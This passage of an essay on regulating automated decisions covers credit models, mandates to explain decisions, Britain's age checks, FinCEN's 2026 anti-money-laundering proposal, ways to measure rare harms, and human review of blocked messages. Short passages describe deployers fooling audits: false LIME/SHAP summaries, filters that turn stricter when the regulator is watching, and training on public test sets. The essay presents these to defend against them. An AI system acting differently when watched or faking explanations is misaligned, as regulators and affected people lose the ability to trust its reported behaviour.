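This is good evidence against limiting lenders to five factors, but weaker evidence against readable models in general. A linear formula that used all 518 factors had an error of 0.0959, about 3% higher than the unchecked tree model, so discarding factors caused most of the loss in accuracy. A commercial credit score alone had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with a targeted check. The paper does not give the approval gap for the linear formula or the credit score, so they may have been less fair. All the simple models learned from data, and a rule that staff wrote by hand would probably have done worse.

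In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession in which a group of riskier borrowers would all default. Checked complex models again served the regulator better than simple ones, and the choice of check made little difference. But in good times they gave the lender an error of about 0.124, compared with 0.104 for its preferred simple model and 0.093 for an unchecked complex model.

The theory assumes that the regulator knows which harm it fears and receives a true summary. If a lender could produce false summaries, as Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP, it would escape either check. The regulator therefore needs to run the model itself or have an independent party run it.

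### When a duty to explain makes people worse off

Requiring fuller explanations can do harm even when they cost nothing to produce. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms that sell an AI-based product, such as loans. Each firm chooses how to explain its decisions, then the quality of its product, then its price. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in what they want from an explanation.

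In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, requiring explanations often leaves society better off, but requiring *full* explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. If firms can choose whether to explain, one may attract customers who value explanations while the other attracts those who care more about something else. A uniform requirement removes this difference and can push firms into a price war they cannot sustain. A voluntary standard sometimes does just as well as a compulsory one.

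This harm differs from the one in the substitution argument. The model sets the cost of adopting explanation methods to zero and leaves out people who use explanations to get around a control, so it cannot show whether firms would switch to weaker controls. Its customers can also choose between two firms, but a benefits claimant has no such choice.

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) estimates that a firm with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million in profit, or 23 cents per customer, if it had to be able to explain how it chooses who gets promotions. The estimate leaves out any benefit to the customers. The cost of explaining a fraud filter could be very different, because fraudsters would read the explanation too.

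*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that people who see only an explanation, and not the whole model, may misread the model and act against their own interests. The sender in the earlier example who deletes a link because it was "half" of the reason for a block faces this risk. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) suggests giving each duty to explain a specific goal, such as showing people when a model is likely to fail. This fits the finding that a summary works best when it targets a particular harm.

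### Requiring a result: Britain's age checks

An *effectiveness standard* is a legal duty to achieve a measured result, whatever technique the deployer uses. Under such a standard, a deployer gains nothing from a rule that is easy to explain if the rule doesn't work.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes close to this. It requires sites that show pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Under guidance from Ofcom, the regulator, a method must be accurate in tests, robust in real conditions, fair to different groups of people, and reliable, meaning it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.

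The law on age checks pushes deployers away from the rule that is easiest to explain. The simplest check is a fixed rule that users must tick a box to confirm they are over 18. Any child can understand why the site refused them and can get in by ticking the box. Ofcom does not accept this check. Facial age estimation, in which a learned model estimates someone's age from a picture of their face, can qualify even though nobody can say exactly why the model judged a 19-year-old to be 16.

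Ofcom has not set a minimum accuracy, so a site cannot know in advance how many errors are too many. Results also depend on more than accuracy. A child can avoid the check by using software to appear to be in another country. A wrongly refused adult can prove their age another way, such as with an identity document, if the site offers that option and they are willing to share one.

### The American proposal on money laundering

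On 7 April 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, proposed new rules for how banks and other financial firms guard against money laundering. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". In a one-page list of the changes, FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that its existing rules set no standard for how effective a firm's programme must be.

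Under the proposal, a bank would first have to establish a programme, which includes assessing its risks, testing the programme independently, appointing a compliance officer in the United States and training staff. Once it has done so, FinCEN would generally act against it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry the programme out. Examiners and auditors could not replace the bank's reasonable judgement with their own. When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses tools such as AI that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. FinCEN also says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model-risk rules to these programmes.

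All of this would give banks less reason to keep old rules that examiners already accept. A bank that replaced its rules with a classifier would have less to fear if an examiner asked why it had closed a particular alert.

But the proposal doesn't measure whether a bank catches criminals. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the formal definition, under which a programme is effective if the bank has properly established and implemented it "in all material respects". A bank with a well-documented rule that misses 94% of suspicious customers, like the invented one in the earlier audit example, might meet this definition. So despite its stated aim, the proposal is closer to a standard for how firms organise their work than to an effectiveness standard in the sense used here.

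Regulators have good reason not to demand perfection. FinCEN (2026) says in its proposal that several commenters on an earlier version asked it to make clear that an effective programme need not prevent all financial crime. *Old Wine New Bottles* (Subject to Inquiry, 2026), a legal commentary, notes that FinCEN accepts this. A regulator could still ask what share of test cases a bank caught without requiring it to catch them all.

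Giving banks credit for using AI could also create a bias against simpler controls. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* explains that the credit would not protect a bank from enforcement and that the proposal requires no particular technology, partly because new tools may not suit smaller banks. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), the credit is for innovations with "demonstrable outputs". The credit rewards good results if examiners check those outputs, but if they check only that a bank has bought an AI system, they could treat a bank with excellent simple rules less favourably than one with a poor classifier.

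The most serious criticism is that the threshold for action may be too high. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, supports a shift toward judging controls by their effectiveness. But its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) argues that a skilled launderer needs only one gap at one bank, which may never amount to a systemic failure. It cites a network that allegedly moved $92 million through branches of three large banks in North Carolina. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* adds that controls usually weaken gradually through understaffing and unresolved problems, so a high threshold may delay action until the damage is done.

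FDD would let examiners act whenever a programme fails to detect a type of crime on the government's published list of priorities. This resembles Blattner and colleagues' targeted check because it focuses on the harm that matters most and ignores average performance. But FDD's proposed wording goes too far, since a single missed transaction could be enough for a finding against a bank. It is easier to defend FDD's suggestion that examiners first see how useful the police found a bank's reports.

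FinCEN does not appear to have finalized its proposal as of early December 2026. Comments closed on 9 June, the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), dated 26 October, still describes the agencies' rules as proposed. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version.

### Measuring harm that is rare or hidden

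An effectiveness standard depends on accurate measurement, but serious harm is often too rare to measure by sampling ordinary cases. In the invented chat service, 200 of 100,000 messages are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two, far too few to estimate what share the filter catches. Reviewers would have to read about 50,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones.

They can save work by sampling unevenly. A reviewer might read one in ten of the messages that the filter nearly blocked and one in a thousand of the rest. To estimate the total, the reviewer would count each harmful message found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as 1,000. This works well if most missed cases are near the threshold, but finding a single harmful message in the second group would add 1,000 to the estimate.

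Another method is to stage attacks. If testers make 300 attempts to get past a control and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed, because at a success rate of 1% the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A regulator can infer little from this figure about attackers who use methods the testers did not think of. Banks could likewise test their money-laundering controls by staging suspicious payments.

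Waiting for real outcomes is slow. Blattner and colleagues point out that a regulator who punishes bad outcomes also cannot easily tell a bad decision from bad luck, so firms may become too cautious. A chat service punished only for harmful messages could protect itself by blocking nearly everything. An effectiveness standard therefore has to limit false positives as well as false negatives.

Deployers can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. A platform could run a stricter filter on messages from accounts it believes belong to the regulator. It could also train its classifier on a public set of test messages, so that it improves on those messages but not on others. Regulators can make cheating harder by keeping test cases secret, replacing them often and comparing test results with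 samples of real decisions.

### Certainty for smaller firms

Large firms can run such tests themselves, but a small firm may prefer a rule that tells it exactly what to do. WLF (2026), a commentary from a legal policy group, says the American proposal "arguably replaces clearer, rule-based" benchmarks with a vaguer idea of effectiveness. The FTA (2026), which represents financial technology firms, asked the agencies to explain what effectiveness looks like in practice. Even large firms want certainty. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, titled one section of its comments "Standards and Key Terms Must be Clear and Immutable". Both industry groups wanted 24 months to prepare instead of 12.

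A standard that never changed would be easy for firms to plan for, but criminals could also learn to get around it. Regulators can offer firms some certainty without fixing the technique permanently. Ofcom's list of age checks that can qualify gives a small site a starting point, and Ofcom can revise the list when people learn to defeat a method. A regulator could also run a free test and accept the result for a year, so that a small firm would know whether its control was acceptable during that time. However, a list of accepted methods could become a new fixed rule, and firms might stop checking whether the method works for their own users.

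### The same tests for rules and models

Publishing error rates puts pressure on deployers even if the law sets no minimum. This can work poorly when every platform chooses its own test cases, as in the EU's platform reports. The American standards agency NIST avoids the problem by testing developers' face recognition and age estimation software on photographs the developers have not seen. It publishes the error rates, including those for different groups of people, so anyone can compare them. But NIST tests only the software, and a deployer who sets the threshold badly can still get poor results from a good product.

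Tests should cover fixed rules as well as learned controls, no matter who runs them. The scope exemptions in the EU AI Act and American bank guidance let a deployer avoid testing by writing its rules by hand. An equal duty would apply to automated decisions however they are made, so a lender that refuses loans automatically would have to measure how often its refusals were wrong.

Employment law offers an older model. In 1978, American agencies issued guidelines that applied the same standard to every method of selecting employees, including written exams, interviews and fixed requirements. If a method selected people from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer had to show that the method was related to the job. An employer therefore gained no legal advantage by replacing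 an exam with a simple rule about education.

The main weakness of equal testing is its cost. A community that blocks twenty words shouldn't have to commission an audit. A regulator could base exemptions on a deployer's size and how much harm a wrong decision can do, but not on the technique used. The OCC's suggestion that examiners classify AI agents by potential harm follows the same logic.

### Making deployers justify their choice

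Regulators could also require deployers to use an interpretable model unless an opaque one works better. Rudin proposed such a rule for some high-stakes decisions, and a milder one that would only require deployers to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. The nearest existing example is the American bank guidance SR 26-2, which suggests comparing a model that is hard to evaluate with other models but does not require it.

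This duty works best for structured data. A lender whose readable scorecard does as well as its neural network has no good reason to use the network, and applicants would get reasons they could check. The weakness is that the deployer chooses which models to compare. In Blattner and colleagues' data, a lender could truthfully report that its tree model was much more accurate than a readable model with five factors. A formula with all 518 factors nearly matched the tree model, but few people would call it readable. An independent party should therefore build the comparison model, or at least have the chance to.

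Deployers of fixed rules should have to justify them too. Otherwise, a benefits office that writes its own points rule would never have to check whether a scorecard learned from past cases would save more households from losing their homes. A duty that applies only to opaque models would help scorecards compete with neural networks, but it would let an office keep a weak handwritten rule without justifying it.

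### Reasons and a human reviewer

These designs do little for the person who has been refused. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% may be excellent on average, but someone whose harmless message it blocked still has no explanation. The moral argument for giving reasons applies to each person, so a regulator cannot satisfy it by publishing statistics.

A deployer can keep a learned classifier, give reasons for its decisions and let people appeal to a human reviewer. The EU's data protection and platform laws already require versions of this, and it takes less staff time than having people make every decision. The classifier in the invented chat service blocks 1,178 messages. If a fifth of the senders appeal and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 20 hours. Reading all 100,000 messages at the same speed would take more than 8,000 hours.

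Morrison Foerster reports that in September 2026 American regulators restated the existing rules on what banks can tell customers about suspicious payments. A bank must keep any suspicious activity report secret, but it may tell a customer that it restricted their account because of suspected fraud, and ask where the money came from. This gives the customer a chance to clear up a mistake without requiring the bank to explain how its classifier works.

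Human review fails if the reviewers simply agree with the software, as some of the recruiters in Buijsman's example seem to have done. One remedy is to show reviewers each case before the classifier's score. Another is to mix in cases with a known answer and measure how often each reviewer gets them right.

The designs differ in whom they help:

| Design | Does it discourage weak fixed rules? | Does it help one person wrongly refused? | Main weakness |
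|---|---|---|---|
| A required result | Yes, if somebody measures the result | No | Rare or hidden harm is hard to measure |
| Published error rates | Yes, if the figures are comparable | Only as support for a complaint | Deployers may choose easy test cases |
| Equal tests for rules and models | Yes | No | Small deployers may struggle with the cost |
| A duty to justify opacity | Only if fixed rules need justification too | Yes, where a readable model replaces an opaque one | The deployer may pick a weak rival |
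| Reasons and human review | It makes classifiers easier to defend | Yes | Reviewers may just approve what the software did |

### One wrongly blocked message under a combined scheme

Suppose a law combines these duties. Lena, a member of the chat service, posts a message that quotes a threat she has received and asks others to report the sender. The classifier blocks her message as a threat. Perspective often misclassified quoted hatred in a similar way.

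Lena immediately gets a notice that software blocked her message under the rule against threats. The service also reran the filter without the quoted sentence, and the message passed, so the service can truthfully tell her in the notice that she could post it without the quotation. For a message about making weapons, the law would let the service name only the rule, because revealing what to remove would help people get around the filter.

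The quotation is the whole point of Lena's message, so she appeals instead of removing it. A reviewer reads the message before seeing the classifier's score, recognises that Lena is the victim of the threat and restores the message the same day. If the reviewer had refused, Lena could have taken the case to an independent body.

The service records the mistake, but Lena's appeal alone doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Every three months, an outside tester runs the filter on messages the service has never seen, including 400 harmless ones that quote threats or insults. Suppose the filter blocks 120 of them, or 30%, although it blocks only 1% of harmless messages overall. The service has to publish both figures and bring the 30% down by an agreed date. It may retrain the classifier, change the threshold or send messages with quotations to a person first, as long as it doesn't start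 letting through many more real threats.

The service could respond by replacing the classifier with a list of threatening phrases, so that it could show Lena the exact phrase that triggered the block. But the tester would run the list on the same messages, and the list would also block many of the quotations while missing threats that were worded differently. The service would have to publish those results too, and it would still have to fix the errors even if it could explain each block.
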